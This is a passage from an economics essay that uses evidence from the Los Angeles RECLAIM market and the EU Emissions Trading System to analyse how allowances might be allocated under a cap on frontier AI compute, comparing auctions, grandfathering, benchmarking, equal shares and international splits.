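The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, began limiting nitrogen oxides from factories, power stations and other large sources around Los Angeles in 1994. It started with 392 facilities. Each received free allowances in amounts that fell over time. An allowance covered one pound of emissions in a single year and could not be saved for later years.

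*The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2004) compared changes in each firm's allowances with changes in its emissions between 1998 and 2001. A 1% increase in allowances was associated with a 0.7% increase in emissions, and Fowlie and Perloff concluded that the initial allocation mattered. Their method removed the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as size. However, the regulator had cut allowances more slowly at facilities where it expected reducing emissions to be difficult, and emissions there would probably have fallen slowly whatever their allocation.

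Four years later, the same two economists reached the opposite conclusion in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008). They used the regulator's random assignment of facilities to two allowance cycles, one running from January to December and the other from July to June. The regulator had staggered the cycles because it feared that firms would all rush to trade at the end of the year, causing price spikes. Allocations shrank with each new cycle, so from January to June the July group still had its previous, larger allocation, about 13% more allowances than it would otherwise have had. If allowances affected emissions, the July group should have emitted more in the first half of each year.

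A simple comparison of 358 facilities linked 10% more allowances to 4.6% more emissions. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the differences in allowances that came from the random assignment, 10% more allowances went with 4.2% lower emissions. The standard error was 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from a fall of 9.7% to a rise of 1.3%, which includes no effect. A second version of the model, which included fuel prices and wages, gave a fall of 0.8%, but its range was much wider and included a rise of 6%.

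Fowlie and Perloff (2013) published the final version under the same title. According to *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the study covered 376 firms and found no detectable effect of the starting allocation. The study could not rule out some effects large enough to matter.

The study comes closest to an experiment on this question, but its test is narrow. The lottery determined the timing of cuts to a facility's allowances, not the total it received over the programme. Fowlie and Perloff therefore couldn't tell whether a larger total would have changed long-term investment, or whether an uneven allocation helped any firm gain market power.

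Trading in RECLAIM was also fairly cheap. Participants estimated brokers' fees at 1% to 3% of a trade's value. In the three-developer example, a 1% fee barely changed final use, and a study this imprecise would not detect an effect that small.

### When European power companies lost their free allowances

The EU Emissions Trading System, a carbon market, made a larger change in allocation. Until 2012, power producers received most of their allowances free. From 2013 they had to buy them, except in some lower-income or poorly connected countries, which could keep giving them out free. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, used data from 2009 to 2017 to compare producers that lost free allowances with producers that could still receive them. If the independence property held, emissions in the two groups should have moved the same way after 2013.

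Zaklan also matched each producer that lost free allowances with one that had similar past emissions and could keep its own. The matching matters because emissions in the two groups may already have been diverging before 2013. The table gives estimates from the version of the model that controls for conditions in each country, with ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Producers compared | Number of firms | Change in emissions after losing free allowances | 95% range |
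|---|---|---|---|
| All, unmatched | 385 | −14% | −23% to −6% |
| All, matched | 352 | −6% | −19% to +7% |
| Larger emitters, matched | 203 | −4% | −13% to +4% |
| Small emitters, matched | 62 | −19% | −38% to 0% |

Larger emitters mostly bought allowances to replace their free ones, as the theory predicts. Small emitters, the lowest quarter of firms by emissions, did not buy noticeably more and seem to have cut their emissions instead. Trading costs may explain this; Zaklan cites an estimate of €0.50 to €1.50 per allowance. Managers may also focus more on emissions when they have to buy allowances for them. In an earlier presentation of the study, Zaklan (2021) put small emitters at less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so even a large response from them would hardly change the total.

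Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, reproduced these figures and then varied the method. They agreed that the data do not contradict independence for the sector as a whole, but found the estimates imprecise. The policy applied to whole countries, so firms in the same country are not fully separate observations. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error in the unmatched comparison, and the 14% fall was no longer statistically significant.

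The result for small emitters depended on how "small" was defined. Zaklan used separate cut-offs for the two groups, so a "small" firm could emit up to about 41,000 tonnes a year in one group and 215,000 in the other. With a single cut-off of about 55,000 tonnes, the estimated fall of 19% became a rise of 10%, with a range that included no effect.

Coiffard and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of the producers that officially lost free allowances received none after 2012, because many still got some for producing heat. When the researchers regrouped firms by the free allowances each actually received, those that had lost more allowances tended to emit more. In one matched comparison, firms whose free allowances covered less than half their emissions emitted about 20% more than the others. The researchers could not explain this.

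Part of the reason may be that a given number of free allowances covers a smaller share of a firm's emissions as they grow, so growing firms are more likely to end up in the group with little coverage. But a measure based only on the fall in free allowances gave a similar result, a rise of 16% among firms with above-median losses. Losing free allowances is unlikely to make a firm pollute more, so the regrouped firms probably differed in some other way. The study supports independence among large power producers, but its estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect.

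### Where researchers do find an effect

Other research on the European market suggests that the starting allocation affected industrial firms. Zaklan cites a 2016 study by Venmans, which found that Belgian firms invested more in cutting emissions when their allowances fell short of their emissions than when they had a surplus. A firm that minimised its costs would invest the same amount in both cases.

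In *Carbon Permits Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, Marchioro compared French industrial plants that had tighter allocations with those that had looser ones. The plants with tighter allocations cut emissions more than others in their sector, partly because some of them left the market. Marchioro estimates that the risk of leaving was at least 50% higher for plants under stricter constraints, and up to 120% higher if the owner had no other plant.

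The initial allocation is only one of two possible explanations for this result. Marchioro traces the exits to plants that emitted far more per unit of output than the EU's benchmark for their product. These plants received few free allowances relative to their needs, but because they polluted heavily, they would have faced high costs under any allocation. As in Los Angeles, the number of allowances a plant received is correlated with its prospects.

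The allocation rules could also produce a real effect. A European plant that closes stops receiving free allowances, so a generous allocation can give its owner enough reason to keep it open. The proof of the independence property assumes that a company keeps a fixed allocation whatever it does. If an AI developer lost its free allowances when it stopped training models, it would have the same reason to continue.

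In other programmes, the outcome depended on the starting allocation because the traders were not simply minimising costs. In the American sulphur dioxide market, state regulators decided which costs utilities could pass on to customers. Some states encouraged utilities to install pollution controls and keep burning local high-sulphur coal, even where buying allowances might have been cheaper. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, governments held the allowances. Russia and Ukraine had far more than they needed because their industries had collapsed, but many possible buyers objected to paying for cuts that had happened anyway. A different allocation could have changed total emissions, since countries short of allowances had reasons besides price not to buy them.

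Uncertainty can also keep firms from trading. Fowlie and Perloff cite earlier studies in which firms facing high transaction costs and unclear rules tended to comply on their own instead of trading. RECLAIM's regulator made 17 substantive changes to the program's rules between 1994 and 2006. By 2003, 12% of the facilities in the program had never bought or sold an allowance, though some may already have had as many as they needed.

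### The European price collapse

The European carbon market is often called a failure in its early years because allowances became so cheap. In the first period, from 2005 to 2007, governments gave nearly all of them away and based the number on emissions forecasts that proved too high. The first verified emissions figures, published in spring 2006, showed a surplus, and the price roughly halved within weeks from about €30 per tonne. Companies couldn't carry these allowances into 2008, so they were almost worthless by the end of 2007.

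The price recovered in the second period and then fell again. The recession after 2008 reduced industrial production, and companies could also meet part of their obligations with cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2 billion allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and the price was below €5.

A low price like this shows that a cap is loose, not that trade has failed. Suppose a slump makes every unit of compute worth $30 million less to A, B and C. Without a cap they would want 70, 50 and 30 units. That adds up to exactly the 150 that the cap allows, so the price of an allowance falls from $30 million to zero. If each developer starts with 50 allowances, A still gets 20 from C, and every unit still goes where it is worth most. If trade had failed, A would be stuck at 50 units, even though another would be worth $20 million to it, and C would be left with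 20 allowances it didn't need.

RECLAIM also had a surplus of allowances at first, then a shortage. According to the regulator, allowances exceeded emissions by 40% to 60% in 1994–96. The 2004 study found no link between allowances and emissions in those early years, as expected when extra allowances had little value. Then California's electricity crisis pushed up demand, and the average price rose from $1.16 a pound in late 1998 to $27.40 two years later. The regulator had predicted about $5.50 for 1999.

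Low allowance prices also limit what we can learn from Zaklan's study. From 2013 to 2017 the European price was mostly between €4 and €8, so power companies could replace the free allowances they had lost fairly cheaply. At today's prices the same loss would cost about ten times as much, and a company short of cash might have to cut production. But a trading cost of €1 matters less when an allowance costs €70 than when it costs €6.

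The EU raised the price by changing the supply of allowances. It postponed auctions of 900 million allowances planned for 2014 to 2016. In 2019 it opened the Market Stability Reserve, which holds back allowances from auctions when too many are in circulation. It also made the cap fall faster, by 2.2% of a fixed baseline each year from 2021 and 4.3% from 2024. The share of allowances it gave away had already dropped from 96% to 43% after the 2013 reform, according to *Third Time's a Charm*, but selling the same number of allowances instead of giving them away would not by itself have tightened the cap. The price passed €100 in early 2023. In spring 2026, analysts at S&P Global expected it to average €68 in the second quarter and €72 in the third.

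The European Commission reports that emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System fell by 1.3% in 2025 and have halved since 2005, against a target of a 62% cut by 2030. These figures show that companies have kept within a shrinking cap, but not how much of the fall the market caused. The Commission credits strong growth in solar power for much of the recent decline. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes most of a 5.5% fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to the weak economy.

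RECLAIM provides somewhat better evidence that a permit market can reduce pollution. Fowlie, Holland and Mansur matched RECLAIM facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California and found that average emissions fell 20% relative to the matched facilities.

### How much carries over to AI developers

In its account of Zaklan's study, the Berlin School of Economics concludes that, in comparable settings, governments can use free allowances in political bargaining without seriously distorting the market. A market limited to frontier AI developers would differ most in having far fewer traders. In RECLAIM, the average firm received 0.5% of the allowances and the largest received 9.3%. Among the five leading American AI developers, even the smallest had about 10% of the group's compute. Small power producers could stay out of the European market with little effect on the total, but if one of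 these five developers stayed out, the market would lose at least a tenth of its volume.

RECLAIM had some trouble with market power even though it included hundreds of firms. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence from Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak that some power companies used allowance purchases to raise California's electricity price in 2000 and 2001. Market power would probably be a bigger problem among five AI developers. Five would also be too few for a study like Zaklan's, whose estimates had wide ranges even with several hundred firms.

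RECLAIM's measurement rules carry over to AI better, at least for compute. Only 14% of its pollution sources had to measure emissions continuously, and most of the others could estimate them from fuel use or operating hours. If a facility's data were missing, the regulator assumed the highest emissions possible. An AI regulator could likewise assume that any chip without records ran at full speed all year, which would give developers a reason to keep good logs. But this rule would not help with chips the regulator didn't know existed, and it has no obvious equivalent for a model's riskiness.

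Evidence from pollution markets is less useful for AI because AI technology changes faster. When RECLAIM began, its regulator published each facility's allowances for 1994 to 2010. It could do that because factories change slowly, so an allocation based on past emissions stays close to what each one needs, and only a modest share of the allowances has to be traded. In AI, a successful product or a better training method could change within months which developer has the best use for compute. An allocation based on last year's use would soon be far from efficient, so any obstacle to trade would do more damage than it did in RECLAIM.

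The RECLAIM evidence also applies poorly to large training runs. Most RECLAIM firms complied through small adjustments, such as better maintenance or a change of fuel, and rarely through major investment. Fowlie and Perloff say their method suits such short-term changes and can't reveal effects on long-term decisions. Deciding whether to start a huge training run is closer to the investment decisions that the study couldn't test. The evidence is more relevant to a cap on inference, because developers can easily adjust how they run models for customers.

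Mistakes in a pollution market are also easier to correct than mistakes in a compute market would be. During the electricity crisis, several RECLAIM facilities couldn't get enough allowances, and total emissions exceeded the cap. The regulator took power stations out of the market in 2001 and charged them $7.50 for each pound above their allocation. People had already breathed the extra pollution, but emissions could come back down. The EU took more than a decade to deal with its surplus of allowances, and could still make up for some of the extra carbon dioxide by tightening later caps. If a loose compute cap allowed a developer to train a dangerous model and its weights leaked, issuing fewer allowances the next year would not recover the weights.

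## How could allowances be handed out, and how do the rules compare?

The rule for handing out allowances determines who receives their value, which is $4,500 million in the three-developer example, where the figures are invented. The rule can also change how much compute developers use, if using more gets them a larger allocation.

### The rules and their formulas

In the table, Q is the cap and n is the number of developers.

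| Rule | Free allowances | What the other letters mean |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | None; the regulator sells all Q | |
| Grandfathering | γ × H | H is the developer's past use; γ is a fraction that is the same for everyone |
| Benchmarking | O × B × C | O is output, B is a standard number of allowances per unit of output, and C is an "assistance factor" |
| Equal shares | Q/n | |
| Shares conditional on safety | Q × s/S | s is the developer's safety score; S is the sum of all the scores |
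| National shares by population | Q × N/W | N is the country's population; W is the population of all the member countries |
| National shares by existing stock | Q × K/T | K is the compute the country already has; T is the total for all the members |

The benchmarking formula, in which B and C do not refer to developers B and C, comes from Bornstein and Bedi. They report that existing carbon markets set the benchmark at 90% of average efficiency or at the level of the best 10% of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1. A regulator could raise it for a company that might otherwise move abroad, or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before.

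### What each developer gains or loses

Grandfathering gives each developer 62.5% of the compute it used before the cap.

| Rule | Free allowances (A, B, C) | A's net value ($ million) | B's net value | C's net value | Public revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Equal shares | 50, 50, 50 | 3,950 | 2,750 | 1,950 | 0 | 8,650 |
| Grandfathering | 62.5, 50, 37.5 | 4,325 | 2,750 | 1,575 | 0 | 8,650 |
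| Auction | 0, 0, 0 | 2,450 | 1,250 | 450 | 4,500 | 8,650 |

The developers use 70, 50 and 30 units after trade under all three rules, but they would lobby for different rules. Under equal shares, C gains $150 million compared with having no cap, while A loses $1,050 million. Grandfathering spreads the loss fairly evenly, at 12.5% to 14% of each developer's original value. An auction costs the three developers a total of $5,850 million, of which $4,500 million goes to the public.

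Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because they think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, as many allowances as Harvey AI, a much smaller company. That argument is reasonable. They also expect that OpenAI would have to limit how many people it served, but that would happen only if trade failed. In the example, A uses 70 units whether it starts with 50 allowances or 62.5, so equal shares reduce its profit but not its service to customers.

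Grandfathering has an advantage if A can move the price. It gives A 62.5 allowances, close to the 70 that A will use, so A has little to gain from manipulating the market.

Suppose the regulator instead ties shares to safety, and an assessor gives A and B a score of 2 and C a score of 1. They receive 60, 60 and 30 allowances. If C then improved its safeguards enough to score 2, all three would get 50, and C would gain $600 million. This gives C a strong incentive to improve, but until it does, it still uses 30 units and creates as much risk as before. Risk weights would give C a similar incentive and also move compute to safer developers immediately.

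Dividing a fixed total by relative scores also gives developers a reason not to share their safety methods with each other. When C improves, A and B lose $300 million each. The regulator could avoid this by scoring each developer against a fixed standard and auctioning any leftover allowances.

### When using compute now earns allowances later

So far, no developer could change its allocation by using more compute. Now suppose that each unit a developer uses this year earns it half an allowance next year, and that the regulator auctions the rest of the 150. If an allowance costs p in both years, a developer pays p to use a unit and gets back half an allowance worth p/2 the next year, so the effective price of the unit is p/2, ignoring interest.

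This does not necessarily lead to more compute. The developers want exactly 150 units when another unit costs them $30 million, so under a fixed cap the market price rises to $60 million and the effective price stays at $30 million. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2005) showed that rewarding past use can be harmless in this way if the cap is fixed and every firm earns allowances at the same rate.

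The free allowances are then worth less than they seem. Each year A uses 70 units, gets 35 allowances free and buys the other 35 at $60 million each, for a total of $2,100 million. It would pay the same for all 70 in a full auction at $30 million each.

The price rises much further if the regulator gives out all 150 allowances in proportion to the previous year's use. A developer that uses an allowance then receives another the next year, so buying one in effect gives it a permanent right to one unit. At 5% interest, that right costs $630 million. A newcomer that wanted 10 units would need $6.3 billion at the start instead of $300 million a year. New York's taxi licences, which are also permanent rights, cost $10 each when the city issued them in 1937 and sold for over $1 million by 2014.

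Compute use does change if the rule treats developers differently. Suppose only C earns half an allowance per unit of compute it uses, as a concession to a young company. The market price rises to $36 million, but C effectively pays only $18 million per unit. A, B and C use 64, 44 and 42 units, and total value falls by $108 million. If C's compute is three times as risky as the others', total risk rises from 210 to 234.

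Böhringer and Lange also consider small trading systems whose price is set by a larger market. If our three developers belonged to such a system, the price would stay at $30 million and the reward would cut their effective price to $15 million. They would use 195 units instead of 150 and buy the extra 45 from people elsewhere who valued them more. If the regulator issued 45 extra allowances instead, it would loosen the cap.

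Governments still tie allowances to recent activity, because it looks unfair to give a shrinking company more than it needs and a growing one less. Böhringer and Lange, quoted by the economist Gregor Zoettl, call this a major policy concern. They write that if free allocation has to follow large changes in a firm's activity, it must depend on output or emissions instead of being fixed.

Basing allowances on past use can encourage waste. At busy European airports, an airline normally keeps its landing slots for the next season only if it uses at least 80% of them. When passenger numbers collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots, until the EU suspended the rule. An AI developer with spare chips could likewise run worthless calculations to protect next year's allocation, and an inspector who counted only FLOP would not notice.

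### A benchmark that returns what a company uses

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme has an extreme form of this problem because the output in their formula is the compute a company uses. A company that exactly meets the benchmark in watts per FLOP, with an assistance factor of 1, receives allowances for all the compute it uses. Using more compute requires more allowances but also earns the company the same number, so the scheme adds nothing to the cost of extra compute.

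Their model misses this effect because it treats F, the number of FLOP a company's free allowances cover, as fixed. But their allocation rule makes F depend on x, the FLOP the company uses:

F = m·x, with m = B × C/E,

where E is the company's own watts per FLOP. If this year's compute sets this year's allocation, the company earns the allowance price b for each of the F − x FLOP it has to spare. With a again the running cost per FLOP, and k setting how fast error falls, its payoff is

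−x^(−k) − ax + b(m·x − x),

and its best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b(1 − m)))^(1/(k+1)).

For a company that meets the benchmark, m = 1, so the allowance price cancels out and x* is the same as with no scheme. With the values from earlier (k = 1, and a and b both 0.01), a company with a fixed allocation uses 7.07 units of computing, while one that meets the benchmark uses 10. A company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark has m = 1.25 and uses about 11.5, because it receives more allowances than it needs for each FLOP, which subsidises its computing.

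Basing allocations on a two-year average, as the EU does, would delay the reward for extra computing but not remove it. The EU also adjusts allocations only when output changes by more than 15%. Under that rule, a company whose computing had grown by 14% would have an incentive to do slightly more to pass the threshold.

Giving allowances in proportion to computing could still save energy. A company that uses less energy per FLOP surrenders fewer allowances but receives the same number, so it keeps the full benefit of better chips and cooling. But a regulator that wants to limit AI computing itself should not use this rule unless it also scales every allocation down to fit a fixed total. The EU applies such a correction to its industrial benchmarks.

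The regulator could also measure output by what customers receive, such as the number of answers. A company that used less computing per answer would then keep its allocation and could sell the allowances it no longer needed. But an answer can be anything from one word to a day's worth of programming, and companies would probably split long answers into short ones to receive more allowances.

### Will developers move abroad?

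Bornstein and Bedi's main argument for free allowances is "AI leakage", their term for companies relocating to avoid paying for allowances. Suppose C could move to a country with no cap at a cost of $700 million. It would be worth $1,100 million there, compared with $450 million if it stayed and bought its allowances at auction, so it would leave. A and B would then use all 150 allowances, and C's 60 units abroad would bring total compute to 210.

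Under grandfathering, C is worth $1,575 million at home and would stay only if leaving meant losing its free allowances. If it could keep them, it would do better to sell them and move. The regulator therefore has to make the allowances conditional on C staying in the country, without making their number depend on C's use.

A developer can also stay in the country and rent compute abroad. If foreign compute costs an extra $12 million per unit and needs no allowance, nobody will pay more than $12 million for an allowance at home. At that price the three developers want 204 units, so they use 150 at home and 54 abroad. The result is the same under an auction, equal shares or grandfathering, because receiving a fixed number of free allowances doesn't change where the next unit is cheapest. To prevent this shift abroad, the regulator would have to require allowances for all the compute a domestic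 developer uses, wherever the chips are, or for any model sold in the country.

### Gaming the rules before they start

If the regulator announced that next year's compute would determine free allowances, developers would have a reason to use more of it, so a scheme meant to slow AI development could at first speed it up. In the example, basing one year of grandfathered allowances on a future year would lead the developers to increase their compute in that year from 240 units to about 273. If the same base year determined ten years of allowances, they would want to use about 443 units, although they might not find enough chips.

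Regulators usually avoid this by choosing a past year as the base year, which suits power stations better than AI developers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power used for frontier models doubles every six months. At that rate it grows sixteenfold in two years, so a two-year-old base year would give very little to a company that had only recently become important.

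Developers could game equal shares in a different way, by splitting up. If A split into two companies that both counted as developers, they would receive 37.5 allowances each, 75 in total, and A's owners would gain $750 million. To prevent this, the regulator would have to count companies with the same owner as one developer. Under safety-based shares, developers would put their effort into impressing the assessor.

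An auction gives a developer no allocation to inflate, though bidders could still agree to keep the price down.

| Rule | Reward for using more compute | What a newcomer gets | Reason to stay in the country | Likely supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | None | The same terms as incumbents, if it can raise the money | None | Taxpayers, or whoever receives the revenue |
| Grandfathering | Only in a base year announced beforehand | Nothing free | Yes, if leavers lose their allowances | Large incumbents |
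| Benchmarking on compute | Strong | Free allowances once it is running | Yes | Efficient and fast-growing companies |
| Equal shares | None | A full share | Yes, if leavers lose their allowances | Small developers |
| Shares conditional on safety | None | A share once assessors have scored it | Yes, if leavers lose their allowances | Developers with good safeguards |

A regulator can also combine rules. In the earlier example, C could raise only $500 million, but with 14 free allowances it could buy the rest of what it needed. The regulator could give C those 14 and auction the other 136. Final use would be 70, 50 and 30, and the public would still collect $4,080 million.

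### The case for auctions

In *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions* (2002), Peter Cramton and Suzi Kerr make the case for auctions, arguing that a government can use the revenue to cut taxes that discourage work and investment. If each dollar of income tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents by discouraging work, replacing $4,500 million of tax with auction revenue would be worth another $1,350 million, which happens to equal the developers' total loss from the cap. Free allowances can't produce this benefit, so the three rules cost the economy the same only if the government does nothing useful with the auction revenue.

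Cramton and Kerr also expect auctions to encourage innovation. Suppose a new training method reduced everyone's need for compute and the price of an allowance fell to $20 million. Under equal shares, C would lose about $200 million on the 20 allowances it sells, so it might prefer to keep the method to itself. Under an auction, C would buy 30 allowances and save about $300 million.

Their other arguments are about politics. Revenue from selling allowances lets a government choose whom to compensate, including workers and customers, whom a free allocation to companies does not reach. Selling them also removes the fight over each company's allocation. But the companies that would lose free allowances are few and well organised, while each taxpayer gains only a little. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU, China, California and South Korea all give allowances away to companies.

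Free allowances may not be enough to win support for a permit market in AI. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) finds that governments rarely use tradable rights outside environmental and natural-resource law. He lists exceptions such as taxi licences, landing slots, liquor licences and rights to develop land, but says lawmakers have adopted few, if any, other proposals.

### Where the money could go

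Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, facilities for evaluating models, and other safety work in countries that lack them. He hopes this would give emerging economies in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America more influence over AI without building a complete industry. The $50 million a year suggested earlier for auditors at five companies would be about 1% of the revenue in the example.

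A government that came to depend on this income might hesitate to tighten the cap. It collects $4,500 million with 150 allowances and slightly more, $4,800 million, with 120, because the price rises to $40 million. But with 60 allowances, revenue falls to $3,600 million. If new evidence of danger called for cutting the cap from 120 to 60, the regulator would have to persuade the finance ministry to give up a quarter of this revenue.

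This conflict would matter most under Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, because people would live on the permit revenue. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and permit sales fund a Citizen's Dividend. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the US government would pay out most of its compute and robot permit fees to all American adults. The payments would start at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035. Adults in other countries, except China, would get $1,200 a year.

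With about 270 million American adults, the 2032 payment would cost around $12 trillion. The scenario's robot permits would bring in $16 trillion, before counting any compute permits, so the two figures are consistent. The 2035 payment would cost about nine times what the US economy produced in 2025, so it is possible only if the economy grows as fast as the scenario assumes.

Growiec and colleagues compare Plan A with other ways of sharing the gains from AI that can do every job. They treat the sale of permits as equivalent to a tax on capital, in this case chips and robots, combined with a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital. If a tax takes a fraction τ of that income and the government pays it out equally, the variance of people's incomes shrinks in proportion to

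(1 − τ)².

A tax of one half would therefore cut the variance to a quarter but leave ownership as concentrated as before. This is why they see more promise in universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. They do think permit charges are harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay before they build, inside closely monitored zones.

The comparison with a capital tax is useful but not exact, because a capital tax takes the same percentage from every owner, while permits cost every developer the same amount per unit. In the three-developer auction, A pays 46% of the value of its compute and C pays 67%, so permits take a larger share from the developer that gets less value from each unit. The comparison also depends on the government selling the permits, since giving them away would raise no revenue to distribute.

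Politicians have proposed dividends that don't depend on permits. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would make the public half-owner of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year, which makes it closer to universal basic capital. Congressional candidate Alex Bores's plan would also fund worker training and independent oversight of AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Neither dividend requires a limit on compute, so a government could adopt one without slowing AI.

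### American and Chinese shares

In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. If the two countries split an international cap in proportion to their existing compute, the United States would get 82% of it, compared with about 20% if they split it by population.

Each side would have a serious argument. The United States could say that its companies paid for their chips and that no country would sign an agreement that required it to switch off most of its chips. China could reply that its stock of chips is small partly because of American export controls, and that its citizens have as much right to the benefits of AI as Americans do.

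They could also disagree about what to count. Tao cites a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters may be as much as tenfold. With a tenfold lead, counting only those clusters would raise the American share by stock from 82% to 91%.

If American and Chinese companies could trade allowances with each other, the choice of rule would mainly shift money between the two countries. With 150 allowances at $30 million each, allocating by population instead of by stock would transfer about $2.8 billion a year from the United States to China. But neither government is likely to let a rival buy allowances freely. Without that trade, the initial allocation would determine how much compute each country used.

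If every country grows at the maximum rate under Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year, each keeps the share it started with, so the limit is close to handing out allowances in proportion to existing stock. It would favour the United States in chips and China in robots, since China already has several times as many industrial robots as the United States. The two governments might accept it because each would keep its lead in chips or robots.

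The United States has already tried to set national limits on compute on its own. An export rule from January 2025 capped the advanced chips that most countries outside a group of close American allies could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that approved American cloud companies could build in those countries beyond the cap. They had to keep at least 75% of their compute in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one of the others. These limits depended on a country's relationship with Washington, not on its population or existing stock. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

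A compromise could start with shares by stock and move gradually towards shares by population, as some negotiators have proposed for carbon dioxide. Halfway through, the United States would have about 51% and China 49%. Equal limits also have a precedent in the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, but those two arsenals were already similar in size. Equality in compute would require the United States to stop adding chips while China caught up, which would take a little over a year if China's stock grew fourfold annually.
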